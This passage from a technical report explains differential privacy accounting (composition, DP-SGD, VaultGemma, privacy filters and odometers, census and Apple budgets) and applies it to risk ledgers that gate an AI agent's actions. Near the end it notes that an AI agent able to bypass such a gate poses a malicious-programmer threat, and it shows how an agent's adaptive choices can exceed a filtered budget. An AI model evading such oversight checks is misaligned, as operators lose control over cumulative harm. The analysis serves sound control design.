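Tracking the privacy loss distribution gives the same answer. This distribution lists every possible loss and its probability for the pair of neighbours that is easiest to tell apart. The losses add, so the distribution of the total is the convolution of the separate distributions, in which the probability of each total is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to reach it. Software rounds the losses up to a grid and uses the fast Fourier transform, which turns convolutions into multiplications. It then computes delta for any chosen epsilon as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)), where L is the total loss. No software is necessary in the example, because the convolution of bell curves is another bell curve. One hundred losses with mean 0.005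 and standard deviation 0.1 give a total with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and epsilon is again 4.89.

Concentrated accounting gave 5.76 instead of 4.89, and the whole gap comes from the final conversion. The addition is exact, since Bun and Steinke's bound on the moments is an equality for Gaussian noise. The conversion uses Markov's inequality, which overstates the tail of a bell curve. The loss exceeded with probability one in a million is 5.25, not 5.76. The rest of the gap, from 5.25 to 4.89, comes from the definition of delta. Keeping the probability of a loss above epsilon below delta is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but the definition requires less. An output with a loss just above epsilon adds only a small fraction of its probability to delta, because the definition counts only the excess over e^ε times the output's probability without Mr. X. Borja Balle and colleagues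 and Clément Canonne and colleagues derived better conversions in 2020, which bring the example down to about 5.2. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) uses these conversions in its experiments.

Gaussian differential privacy is also useful when the noise isn't Gaussian, because Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem showing that when many mechanisms each lose a little privacy, their combined trade-off curve approaches a Gaussian one. For 1,000 queries at ε = 0.1 each, μ is about √(1,000 × 0.01), or 3.16. With a delta of one in a million, that gives a total epsilon of 19.4, close to the exact theorem's figure of a little over 19.

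An approximation can understate the loss, though. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, note that Gaussian approximations do so at the sampling rates used in practice to train neural networks. A strict Gaussian guarantee can instead overstate the loss. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, consider a simple mechanism that uses a person's data with some small probability p and then adds Gaussian noise. The smallest valid μ is 1/σ however small p is, so the guarantee does not improve when the mechanism uses the person's data less often. The full loss distribution does reflect that improvement, but exact accounting can fail when the analyst also chooses the privacy loss of each step along the way, whereas Rényi accounting remains valid.

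### Training neural networks

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors on training examples. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) makes this process private by treating each adjustment as a noisy release. At each step, the method draws a random batch and computes a gradient for each example (the direction in which that example would move the parameters). It scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, sums the results, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. C is the sum's sensitivity, because no single example can change the sum by more than C. The finished model is computed only from these noisy sums, so it can't reveal more about the training examples than they do.

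Training takes thousands of steps, and each example takes part in only a small, random share of them. The accounting has to count less privacy loss at each step because of that randomness. Concentrated differential privacy can't do this because it requires a bound at every order, and at high orders the rare steps that include the example dominate the average. Abadi and colleagues instead computed the moments of the loss over a range of orders, added them across steps, and applied Markov's inequality at the end. They introduced this method, the moments accountant, a year before Mironov based a definition of privacy on the same quantities.

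In the paper's main comparison, each batch contains 1% of the data on average, σ is 4, and delta is one in 100,000. After 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data, advanced composition gives an epsilon of 9.34 and the moments accountant gives 1.26. After 400 passes, the figures are 24.22 and 2.55. The training and the noise are the same in both cases, so the lower figures come entirely from a tighter proof. An epsilon of 9.34 allows an observer's odds to grow more than 11,000-fold, while 1.26 allows them to grow by a factor of 3.5.

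*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google used a later version of this method to train a language model with a billion parameters from scratch. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences and a noise multiplier (σ) of 0.614. The accountant, which convolves privacy loss distributions, gives an epsilon of at most 2.0 with a delta of at most 1.1 in 10 billion. The developers prompted the model with the openings of about a million passages from its training data and found no case where it reproduced the rest of the passage, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy all had detectable memorisation.

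The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not one person. A long document may fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. If that produces seven identical sequences, applying the guarantee once per copy allows an epsilon of 14 and a larger delta. The training set has 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so delta is about one over the number of sequences, although it should usually be much smaller. A delta this large matters less here than it would for a mechanism that publishes whole records, because with Gaussian noise most losses that exceed epsilon do so only slightly.

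Privacy also lowers performance. VaultGemma scores about 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with about 40% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size. Its developers rate it as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

### When the accountant describes a different mechanism

A privacy guarantee applies only to the procedure assumed in the privacy analysis. Abadi and colleagues assumed Poisson subsampling, in which each example enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. They say in the same paper that, for efficiency, they instead shuffled the data and split it into batches of equal size. Many later projects did the same, and the usual view was that the difference didn't matter.

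Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the choice between Poisson subsampling and shuffling can greatly change the privacy guarantee. For one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and a delta of one in a million, Poisson subsampling gives an epsilon below 1.96 when computed with loss distributions, or below 3.43 with Rényi accounting. With shuffling, the true epsilon is above 10.99. Someone who shuffles the data but reports the 1.96 bound would therefore claim that an observer's odds can change by a factor of at most about seven, when the real limit is nearly 60,000.

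Poisson subsampling includes each example in a batch independently of the others. With shuffling, every example must go into a batch and every batch has a fixed size, so the batches without a given example can help an observer work out which batch contains it. At this noise level, shuffling gives almost no more privacy than a fixed, publicly known order, which would give an epsilon of 10.997.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the result to many passes and proposed truncated Poisson subsampling as a remedy. This method draws batches independently, pads small ones with dummy examples and trims large ones to a maximum size. With the same noise, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained with shuffling. VaultGemma's developers used the method, and padding took up less than 2% of each batch. Even so, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy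 Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling. Another option is random allocation, which places each example in a random batch without fixing the batch sizes. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) proves tight bounds for it and gives a counterexample showing why the same proof doesn't work for shuffling.

Ordinary software bugs can also make the code differ from the mechanism that was proved private. *Detection and Resolution of Periodic Artifacts in OpenDP's Discrete Laplace Sampler* (2026) traces irregular noise in OpenDP, an open-source privacy library, to a bug in the library it used for exact arithmetic. The measured privacy losses suggest that the faulty noise exceeded the promised epsilon, and the developers have since fixed the bug. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), an audit of several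 libraries, found that violations came from engineering, not from the proofs. One recurring cause was confusion over which datasets count as neighbours.

### Exponential-moment budgets for harm

The adding-up argument doesn't depend on privacy. Let H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ be the harms from an agent's actions, measured in a common unit such as dollars. Suppose that for some positive s, the gate can find a number Kᵢ(s) for each action such that

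E[e^(sHᵢ) | everything before action i] ≤ e^(Kᵢ(s)).

Taking the last action first and working backwards, as before, gives

Pr(total harm ≥ h) ≤ exp(K₁(s) + K₂(s) + … + Kₙ(s) − sh).

The operator can add Kᵢ(s) to a ledger for each action, and the final total bounds the chance that harm reaches any given amount. This calculation, with the same K for every refund, gave the $3,100 limit on mistaken refunds.

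The method is more useful when the actions differ. Suppose the agent handles the same 1,000 complaints, where a mistake can cost up to $100, and also places 100 orders with suppliers, where a mistake can cost up to $1,000. The expected loss is at most $1 for each refund and each order, whatever has happened before. Adding the orders raises the total expected loss by a tenth, from $1,000 to $1,100, but the limit that holds except with probability one in a million rises from $3,100 to about $6,000. A ledger of expected losses would count an order the same as a refund. In this ledger, at the best s for the combined job (0.38, with harm in units of $100), an order adds more than nine times as much as a refund because its possible losses are larger.

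For a harm that must not happen even once, adding the allowances gives a tighter bound than using exponential moments. If each of 1,000 actions has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the union bound on the chance of any disaster is 10%. The best exponential-moment bound is about 25%, because Markov's inequality is loose here too.

To use this kind of ledger, an operator needs to know more than the average harm of each action, because the exponential moment depends heavily on rare, large losses. The operator needs either a cap on the harm H or proof that very large harms become unlikely fast enough. Otherwise the average of e^(sH) may be infinite for every positive s, as it is when the probability of a loss above h falls only like a power of h. An operator can cap refunds, but nobody can easily cap the damage from a leaked password.

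The operator also needs a bound on how often the large losses happen, and that bound must hold whatever the agent has done before. Past records give limited help. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 consecutive orders without a failure, and the result applies only if future orders resemble past ones.

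## Privacy filters and odometers: budgets for choices made along the way

The composition theorems described so far require an analyst to fix the number of questions and the privacy loss allowed for each one at the start. Analysts rarely know all this in advance. They want to use more of the budget when they find a promising pattern and to stop when they have the answer. AI agents also decide after each action whether to continue and how much risk to take next. Fully adaptive composition is the theory of budgets for people and agents who make these choices as they go.

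### Choosing when to stop

Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking noisy questions, each with the same epsilon, until an answer exceeds a threshold. Nobody can promise a total epsilon beforehand, because the analyst might go on for a very long time. If the analyst stops after k questions, basic composition can be applied as if k had been fixed in advance, but advanced composition can't, because the analyst can choose to stop when the loss is unusually high.

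Randomised response with a very small ε shows the problem. Each answer has a privacy loss of either ε or −ε, with almost equal probability, and the analyst can tell which from the answer itself. After five answers, the total loss exceeds 3ε only if all five losses are positive, which has a probability of about 3.1%. After eight answers, the total exceeds 4ε with a probability of about 3.5%. So a limit of 3ε for five answers and a limit of 4ε for eight each hold with a probability above 96%.

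Now suppose the analyst stops after five answers if all five losses are positive, and otherwise goes on to eight. About 5.1% of the time, the total then exceeds the limit for the number of answers given. Researchers who collect data until their result becomes statistically significant make the same mistake. Adding more stopping points makes exceeding the limit more likely. Advanced composition allows the total loss after k answers to exceed its mean by only a fixed multiple of √k, and in an unlimited run the total is certain to exceed that allowance at some point, however large the multiple.

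Stopping is the simplest case of choosing epsilon along the way, since an analyst who stops in effect sets it to zero for every later question.

### Two kinds of meter

Rogers and colleagues defined two algorithms for this setting. Both use the epsilons and deltas of the mechanisms the analyst has chosen.

| | Privacy filter | Privacy odometer |
|---|---|---|
| Set at the start | A budget: ε and δ | A failure probability: δ |
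| Input at each step | The costs so far and the cost of the proposed mechanism | The costs so far |
| Output | Continue or halt | An upper bound on the loss so far |
| Guarantee, whatever the analyst does | The loss exceeds ε before the filter halts with probability at most δ | The loss ever exceeds the current reading with probability at most δ |

A curator consults the filter before running each mechanism. The filter includes the proposed mechanism's privacy parameters, sets all later ones to zero, and halts if the result would exceed the budget. Halting can't give away a secret, because the parameters depend on the data only through answers the analyst already has, whereas the custodian who read the history of questions and refused dangerous ones could give away a secret by refusing.

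A filter enforces a hard cap on privacy loss, so the whole interaction is (ε, δ)-differentially private. An odometer gives no such guarantee in advance, as *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out, because nothing limits how high the reading can go. It suits a curator who wants to track privacy loss but hasn't decided how much to allow.

If all the privacy parameters are fixed in advance, one formula can serve as both filter and odometer. Under full adaptivity, an odometer is harder to build because its bound has to hold at every moment when somebody might stop, while a filter's has to hold only for a single level of loss. Rogers and colleagues prove that an odometer's bound must therefore be looser. Their adversary can ask for up to n randomised responses and stops as soon as the loss is far enough above its mean. With probability at least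 δ, the excess at some step k is at least a constant times ε√(k ln(ln n/δ)). Advanced composition has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(ln n/δ), so no odometer can match it in general.

The gap is small in practice. When n is one million and δ is one in a million, the extra logarithm raises the square root by about 9%.

### The pure filter and the Rényi filter

The simplest filter adds up the epsilons and halts before the sum exceeds the budget. The proof of basic composition still works when the analyst chooses each epsilon based on earlier answers, because it applies to each sequence of answers separately. For the same reason, the running sum is a valid odometer.

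Rogers and colleagues show that a filter can add up deltas in this way too. If their sum stays within a limit on every path, the chance of one or more of the rare failures they allow for is at most that limit. This is the closest counterpart to adding up an agent's allowances for harm.

The square-root saving is harder to keep because it relies on averages, and the average now runs over paths that use different amounts of the budget. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, showed that Rényi accounting can handle this without weakening the guarantee. The curator picks an order α and a budget B at the start. Before each mechanism runs, the curator computes its Rényi parameter rᵢ at that order, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, and halts if adding rᵢ would bring the running total above B. The whole interaction then satisfies Rényi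 differential privacy of order α with parameter B, just as if the analyst had fixed every rᵢ in advance.

The proof that Whitehouse and colleagues give for a closely related filter explains why. Keep track of the quantity

Mₙ = exp( (α − 1) × (L₁ + … + Lₙ − r₁ − … − rₙ) ),

where Lᵢ is the loss at step i. It starts at 1. By the definition of rₙ, the average of e^((α − 1)Lₙ), given the history, is at most e^((α − 1)rₙ). So the expected next value of M is never more than its present value. A process with this property is a supermartingale, and one can picture it as the fortune of a gambler in games that are fair or worse. The optional stopping theorem implies that no rule for quitting, based only on what has already happened, can raise this gambler's expected fortune above its starting value. M therefore averages at most 1 at whatever point the interaction ends. Since the r's sum to at most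 B by then,

E[e^((α − 1)L)] ≤ e^((α − 1)B),

where L is the total loss. This is exactly the definition with parameter B. Each rᵢ enters M only when step i arrives, so nobody has to know it earlier.

Feldman and Zrnic used the filter to give every person a separate budget. Ordinary accounting assigns everyone the largest privacy loss that anybody's data could incur, although most people have little effect on most statistics. In the earlier example, 100 counts with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 gave everyone a ρ of 0.5. If each person belongs to at most four of the groups counted, noise with a standard deviation of 2 keeps everyone's ρ at or below 0.5. Because the analyst picks the groups along the way, the curator can't know in advance how many each person will belong to, and each person's total loss is random. The filter therefore leaves people out of later counts once their own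 budget is used up. The privacy guarantee then holds for any number of counts, but the counts are accurate only as long as few people have run out. Each person's running total also has to stay secret, because it depends on their data.

The Rényi filter can't accept a mechanism with a small chance of unlimited loss. Whitehouse and colleagues removed this limitation by splitting each (εᵢ, δᵢ)-differentially private mechanism into a part with a ρ of at most εᵢ²/2 and a part that occurs with probability δᵢ and has no bound on its loss. Their filter keeps running sums of the εᵢ²/2 and the δᵢ, and halts before either sum exceeds its limit.

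Suppose the total budget is ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and each mechanism is pure with ε = 0.01. Their filter allows 349 mechanisms, the same number that the advanced composition formula allows an analyst who plans everything beforehand. The pure filter allows 100, and the more complicated filter that Rogers and colleagues proposed in 2016 allows 147.

Whitehouse and colleagues also improved the odometers. They measure progress by the sum of the squared epsilons, which they call "intrinsic time", instead of by the number of mechanisms. After the same 349 mechanisms, one of their odometers, tuned to be tightest around that point, reads about 1.08. The 2016 odometer would read more than 1.6 for a dataset of a million people. No odometer is best for all purposes, because a bound that is tight early has to be looser later.

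### A filter with exact accounting can fail

Exact accounting gave a lower epsilon than Rényi accounting when all the costs were fixed in advance, so a filter based on it would be useful. The obvious design, known as the natural filter, convolves the loss distributions of all the mechanisms so far with that of the proposed one. It continues if the result is within the budget. In 2026, Tran and colleagues and Regehr and colleagues independently showed that this filter can fail to meet its privacy guarantee.

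Suppose two neighbouring datasets differ only in whether Mr. X has a trait, and the budget is ε = ln 8 with δ = 1/16. The analyst begins with a randomised response at ε = ln 3, which gives the true answer with probability three quarters. The analyst can then either repeat the question with fresh randomness, again at ε = ln 3, or use a mechanism that reveals the truth about Mr. X with probability 1/16 and otherwise reveals nothing. Neither option is worse for Mr. X in every respect, because repeating the question often gives modest evidence while the other mechanism occasionally gives certainty. Their trade-off curves (the lowest rate of missed detections for each rate of false alarms) therefore cross.

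The filter allows the analyst either to repeat the question or to gamble. If the analyst repeats the question, the total loss exceeds ln 8 only when both answers are true, in which case it is ln 9. This happens with probability 9/16, and delta includes a fraction 1 − 8/9 of that probability, which is 1/16. If the analyst gambles, the total loss exceeds ln 8 only when the gamble reveals the truth, which again gives a delta of 1/16.

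Suppose the analyst instead repeats the question after a "yes" and gambles after a "no". If Mr. X has the trait, the probability of getting either two yeses or a "no" followed by a revelation that he has it is 9/16 + 1/4 × 1/16, or 37/64. If he doesn't have it, only two false yeses can produce this event, with probability 4/64. The budget limits the first probability to 8 × 4/64 + 4/64, or 36/64, so the interaction exceeds the budget even though every path passed the filter's check. The interaction's true delta at ln 8 is 5/64 instead of 4/64.

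After a "yes", the total loss is already high enough that a little more evidence can take it over the limit, but after a "no", only conclusive evidence can. In each case, the analyst picks the more damaging continuation. The filter instead averages each continuation's damage over both cases and compares the larger average with the budget. The average of the maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, and here it is larger, so the filter underestimates the average damage.

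Tran and colleagues found the same failure in the mechanisms used to train neural networks. In their example, each step uses a person's data with probability one half and then adds Gaussian noise. After a moderately strong opening step, the adversary chooses between two fairly strong steps and a pair with one very weak step and one extremely strong one. The second option resembles the gamble because the extremely strong step, if it uses the person's data, almost completely reveals their presence in the dataset. The curves of the two continuations cross, and choosing between them after the opening step breaks a budget that both satisfy.

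Regehr and colleagues give a general formula for the worst case. Treat the interaction as a game in which the filter's rule Γ determines which mechanisms the analyst may use next. Write W(Γ) for the worst loss distribution that the game can produce. Then

W(Γ) = sup { L ⊕ W(Γ after L) : L is a permitted first move },

where L is a mechanism's loss distribution and ⊕ means convolution. The supremum, sup, of several distributions is the least revealing distribution that is still at least as revealing as each of them. This is a Bellman equation, which solves a game by combining each possible first move with the worst that can follow it. In the example, the natural filter checks

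sup { opening ⊕ repeat, opening ⊕ gamble },

but the equation gives the worst case as

opening ⊕ sup { repeat, gamble }.

No single strategy attains this worst case in full, because the best strategy is different for each rate of false alarms. A filter has to protect against all of these strategies.

### When the order of mechanisms matters

The two expressions agree if one continuation is more revealing than the other in every respect, because the analyst then has no reason to vary the choice. Filters that track privacy loss as a single number avoid the problem because, of two epsilons or two Rényi parameters at the same order, one is at least as large as the other, and adding the same amount to both doesn't change that.

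Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate mechanisms that nobody uses in practice, the natural filter is safe for every budget exactly when all the permitted mechanisms and their combinations can be placed in a single ranking from least to most revealing. Mathematicians call such a family totally ordered. Gaussian mechanisms meet this condition because any combination of them is equivalent to another Gaussian mechanism, and a larger μ is always more revealing.

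Pure mechanisms fail this condition once there are three steps. Two randomised responses at ε = 0.6 can produce a loss of 1.2, which a single one at ε = 1 can't, but the single one is better for guessing Mr. X's answer, so neither option is more revealing overall. The filter can fail even with a well-behaved budget, as it can for (ε, δ) mechanisms under an (ε, δ) budget and for general mechanisms under a Gaussian budget. Tran and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under stronger assumptions, and they revised those assumptions after Matthew Regehr found a gap in an earlier version. Regehr and colleagues' result also covers the rounded distributions that accounting software uses.

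These theorems show that some budget and some strategy defeat the filter. They don't imply that every use of it is unsafe, and Regehr and colleagues put a limit on the damage. They consider symmetric mechanisms, for which telling x from x′ is as hard as telling x′ from x. If the natural filter enforces an (ε, δ) budget over at most k of these, the interaction is at least (χ(ε + 1), χδ)-differentially private, where χ grows no faster than

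(ln k + ln(1 + 1/ε)) × ln(1/δ).

This polylogarithmic factor isn't small enough to rely on in practice, though theorists consider it small. For 1,000 mechanisms with ε = 1 and a delta of one in a million, the product is about 100 before including the unspecified constant. Regehr and colleagues didn't try to optimise it, and they don't know whether the dependence on k is necessary.

Their proof replaces the natural filter with a more permissive one that is easier to analyse. They sort losses by size into bands, each covering losses up to twice as large as the band below, and give each band its own budget. Each mechanism uses some of a band's budget according to how likely its loss is to fall in that band. Any sequence the natural filter accepts stays within every band's budget, and the total used from each budget is an ordinary sum.

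Regehr and colleagues propose tracking the remaining budget instead of the amount used, which gives curators a sound filter that still uses exact distributions. After a mechanism with loss distribution L, the curator replaces the budget B with a smaller budget B′, called a residue, such that B′ ⊕ L is no more revealing than B. The filter's validity follows by induction from the Bellman equation. If the rest of the game is no more revealing than B′, the whole game is no more revealing than B′ ⊕ L, which is within B. The pure and Gaussian filters are residue filters, and the Rényi filter works on the same principle.

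This idea improves the Gaussian filter. The older version finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian mechanism is at least as revealing as the proposed mechanism, then subtracts μ² from the squared budget. For a pure mechanism with a small epsilon, this uses about (π/2)ε². The new filter directly finds the largest Gaussian budget that can remain, and it uses only about ε² when the budget is large compared with the mechanism. With a total μ of 1 and mechanisms at ε = 0.1, the older filter allows 63 mechanisms, and no accounting method could allow more than 100, even with everything planned in advance. As budgets grow and mechanisms shrink, the new filter approaches that maximum, which is about 57% more than the older filter allows (a factor of π/2).

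### Charging for what actually happened

All of these filters subtract from the budget a bound on what each mechanism could reveal. A curator might prefer to subtract the loss that actually occurred, which is often much lower. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) compares filters that use only the plan, filters that also use the analyst's choice of mechanisms, and filters that use the outputs as well. At each level, it gives cases in which the filter with more information allows arbitrarily more releases under the same guarantee. In one case, each release has a small chance of causing any loss, and a filter that can detect the first loss stops further releases when it occurs.

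But a rule based only on actual losses can be badly wrong. With the "name and shame" mechanism, the actual loss is zero until the records are released, so the recorded total stays at zero and another run is always allowed. A harm ledger that counted an agent's accidents but not its near misses would have the same defect.

Taylor and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every filter that makes no random choices and bases its decisions only on the accumulated loss and the rules for present and future releases. Such a filter can't be both safe for every process and even minimally useful. Randomising the decision to halt can help. If a budget has room for a risky release with probability one half but not with certainty, the filter can toss a coin to decide whether to permit it.

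### Budgets for more than one kind of risk

The results on the natural filter suggest that when a budget covers several kinds of risk, checking the path an agent actually took may not bound the risk of the whole interaction. This can happen when two actions can't be ranked because each is worse in one respect. The theorems concern privacy loss, so applying them to harm is an inference, but it's easy to construct an example with money.

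Suppose an operator will accept a 5% chance that an agent loses more than $1,000 in total. The agent's opening trade loses $900 with probability 10% and otherwise loses nothing. The agent can then make either a small trade, which loses $200 with probability 50%, or a large one, which loses $2,000 with probability 5%. The total loss exceeds $1,000 with probability 5% if the agent always makes the small trade second (10% × 50%), and also if it always makes the large one. A gate that combines the loss distributions of the trades, as the natural filter would, therefore accepts either sequence. But an agent that makes the small trade after losing $900, and the large one otherwise, loses more than $1,000 with probability 9.5%.

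The agent needn't intend any harm; it might just habitually trade cautiously after a loss. The small trade is the more dangerous one when the agent has only $100 to spare, even though it looks safer by most measures.

A ledger that records a single number for each trade avoids this failure. That number can be the probability, given everything so far, that the trade takes the total over $1,000. After a $900 loss, this probability is 50% for the small trade, so the gate blocks it. Another option is the exponential-moment ledger. If the operator fixes s at the start, the supermartingale argument holds for harm as it does for privacy loss. With several kinds of harm, such as lost money and leaked data, an operator can keep a separate ledger for each or fix an exchange rate between them in advance. Either choice loses some precision, and the gate will block some safe sequences.

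The analogy assumes that the amount deducted from the risk budget for each action is a true upper bound on that action's risk given the agent's whole history, including whatever led the agent to choose it, but a gate can only estimate such a bound.

It also assumes that the ledger records every action. *DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that tracks a program's privacy cost with odometers and caps it with filters. The paper assumes a programmer who is honest but makes mistakes, because a malicious one could use Python's own features to bypass the monitor and read the raw data. An AI agent that can bypass the gate poses the same kind of threat.

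## How deployed privacy systems keep, reset and exhaust a budget

In a composition theorem, the budget is given, but anyone running a real system has to decide whose privacy loss the budget limits, whether it refills, who shares it, and what happens when it runs out. These decisions can affect the protection far more than the choice of composition theorem.

### The unit of protection

Differential privacy compares two neighbouring datasets, which in most of the examples so far differ in one person's data. Many real releases protect a smaller unit, and Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, lists several. A Facebook dataset of shared web links protects single actions, such as one user viewing one post. Google's Community Mobility Reports protect what one user contributed in a single day, and LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API protects what one member contributed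 in a month.

The same ε protects a person less when it applies to a smaller unit of data. Suppose a company publishes new statistics every day, with ε = 0.1 for each person-day. For someone who appears in the data every day for a year, the bound on total privacy loss is 36.5 under basic composition, or about 12 under advanced composition with a slack of one in a million.

Facebook's team chose how much noise to add to protect single actions so that 99% of users would also get a stated guarantee covering all their actions. The most active 1% get less protection. Desfontaines points out that adding inactive users to the dataset weakens the guarantee for everyone else, because more of the active users then fall into the top 1%.

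The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with epsilon and the unit of protection at the top. These depend on correct algorithms and secure software, which depend in turn on who can reach the raw data and how the organisation collects it. The draft version (NIST, 2023) calls an epsilon of 1 or less conservative and notes that many deployments use values between 1 and 20, where the protection is less certain. The draft defines the guarantee by epsilon and the unit of protection together, so an epsilon quoted without its unit is incomplete.

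A harm budget needs a unit too. If the budget allows a 1% chance of serious harm per episode, an operator who runs 1,000 episodes should expect up to ten serious harms on average.

### Budgets that refill

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy but didn't publish its budget. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the budget by decompiling the software, watching it run and changing its settings. The computer randomises each record with an epsilon of 1 or 2 before storing it. Each type of data has a balance, which limits how many records the computer may send to Apple. The balance grows by a fixed number every day and falls by one for each record sent.

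Each day the balance rose by two records for new words, at ε = 2 each, and by ten for deep links (links that open a particular page inside an app), one for emoji and one for search lookups, at ε = 1 each. That allowed a total privacy loss of 16 a day. Macs didn't yet collect deep links, so their total was 6, and on iPhones with slightly older settings it was 14. Unused balance carries over, so someone who avoids emoji for 20 days can send 20 emoji records soon afterwards.

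The permitted loss is therefore 16 times the number of days since the user opted in, or 5,840 after a year, with no lifetime limit. Advanced composition doesn't help much, because the mean loss is no longer small when epsilon is 1. For randomised response it is about 0.46 per answer, so the loss from a year of daily answers about one unchanging fact would average about 169. The real exposure is probably lower, because people's use of emoji changes and Apple sends no user or device identifiers with the reports, which makes it harder to link one person's reports. Tang and colleagues leave open how much this helps.

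The balance also counts records, so it doesn't reflect how much epsilon each record uses. In a test version of iOS 11, Apple raised the epsilon for emoji from 1 to 2, allowed as many as ten emoji records per report instead of one, and added new types of data from the Safari browser. These changes raised the permitted daily privacy loss by an epsilon of at least 29, and users had no way to know.

An organisation that keeps publishing new data must eventually renew its privacy budget, because any fixed budget runs out. The effect on privacy depends on whether old data gets a new budget too. *Working with privacy budgets*, the documentation for the commercial data platform Snowflake, says that the recorded privacy loss resets to zero every week by default. The stated reason is that analysts have learned nothing yet about newly added data. But analysts can also use the new budget to query any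 old rows still in the table. An administrator can also reset the loss manually at any time.

A safer design gives each week's data its own budget and never refills it. A person's total privacy loss still grows with the number of weeks, but the loss on any one week's data is permanently limited.

An agent's harm ledger has no equivalent of fresh data, because the same customers and systems are at risk each day. Resetting the budget daily limits how much risk the agent takes per day, but not the total. An agent with a 0.1% budget that resets every day can have a 31% chance of causing serious harm within a year. If unused budget carries over, an agent that uses almost none for a month can then take a month's risk in one afternoon.

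### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau instead fixed a budget for a single release, the population tables that states use to redraw electoral districts. In April 2021 it published trial tables with a total epsilon of 12.2. Users wanted more accuracy, and in June the Bureau raised the total to 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for housing units. Delta was one in ten billion.

The Bureau did its accounting for people in ρ, the single-number version of Rényi accounting, with a total of 2.56. It divided this among six geographic levels:

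| Level | Share of the budget for people | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 0.06 |
| States | 35.1% | 0.90 |
| Counties | 10.9% | 0.28 |
| Tracts | 16.8% | 0.43 |
| Block groups | 30.6% | 0.78 |
| Blocks | 4.0% | 0.10 |

How the budget is divided determines which statistics are accurate. Blocks, the smallest areas, got only 4% of the budget, so counts for a single block are very noisy.

An epsilon of 17.14 allows an observer's odds to grow by a factor of about 28 million, but that is close to the worst case. With a ρ of 2.56, the average loss is at most 2.56, which corresponds to a factor of about 13. The budget doesn't cover the figures the Bureau published without noise, including each state's total population, or later tables from the same census, which the Bureau gave additional budget.

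The census shows that bargaining over accuracy helps set a budget. An AI agent's operator will face similar pressure to raise the limit when the gate blocks useful work, but if the operator raises it mid-job, the budget no longer caps cumulative risk.

### Disjoint groups and individual accounts

The Bureau can publish statistics for millions of census blocks without adding up their privacy losses, because each person lives in only one block. This property is called parallel composition. If a curator splits a dataset into groups that don't overlap and runs an ε-differentially private mechanism on each, adding a person to the data changes only that person's group. The output probabilities for every other group stay the same, so their likelihood ratios are 1 and their privacy losses are zero. The total loss is therefore at most ε, however many groups there are. If the groups have different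 epsilons, the bound is the largest one.

The groups must be disjoint, and a person's group must depend only on that person's own record. If neighbouring datasets can differ by a changed record instead of an added one, the change might move Mr. X from one group to another, which affects both groups and makes the bound 2ε. The six geographic levels in the census overlap, since Mr. X counts towards his block, his tract, his county and so on, so the privacy losses from each level add up.

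Parallel composition applies to harm only when the budget limits each person's risk separately. Suppose 50 agents each serve a different customer, each has a 0.1% chance of harming that customer, and none can affect another agent's customer. Each customer's risk is at most 0.1%, but the chance that at least one customer is harmed can be nearly 5%. An operator who wants to avoid any serious harm must still add the risks.

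Individual accounting deducts from each person's privacy budget only for what their own data could reveal. Feldman and Zrnic's Rényi filter does this in theory. *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical version for advertisers, who want to know which ads lead to purchases. A person's browser stores the ads it has displayed. After a purchase, it sends an encrypted report on the relevant ads to an aggregation service, which adds up many people's reports and releases only a noisy total. The browser tracks a separate budget for each advertiser and each week of data.

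Suppose Ann buys shoes for $70, and the advertiser's query covers purchases of up to $100. The aggregation service adds Laplace noise with scale 100/ε, enough to protect a $100 purchase. Ann can change the total by at most $70, so her privacy loss is at most 0.7ε, and her browser deducts only that from her budget. It deducts nothing for weeks in which she saw no relevant ad.

In a test with 80 queries on synthetic advertising data, a central ledger that deducted the worst-case privacy loss for everybody ran out of budget after three queries, while Cookie Monster completed all 80. Its average budget use was as little as 1/206 that of a simpler system that also kept budgets on people's devices but deducted from them even for weeks with no relevant ads.

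A harm ledger could similarly save budget by charging each action for the harm it could do in its actual circumstances. For example, deleting a file with three verified backups would use less of the budget than deleting the only copy.

### Several sessions at once

Some mechanisms answer a series of questions instead of just one. One example compares a series of counts with a secret noisy threshold, which it keeps from question to question. An analyst might use two such mechanisms at once and choose each question to the first after seeing an answer from the second. The usual proof of composition doesn't cover this directly, because it assumes that one mechanism finishes before the next begins.

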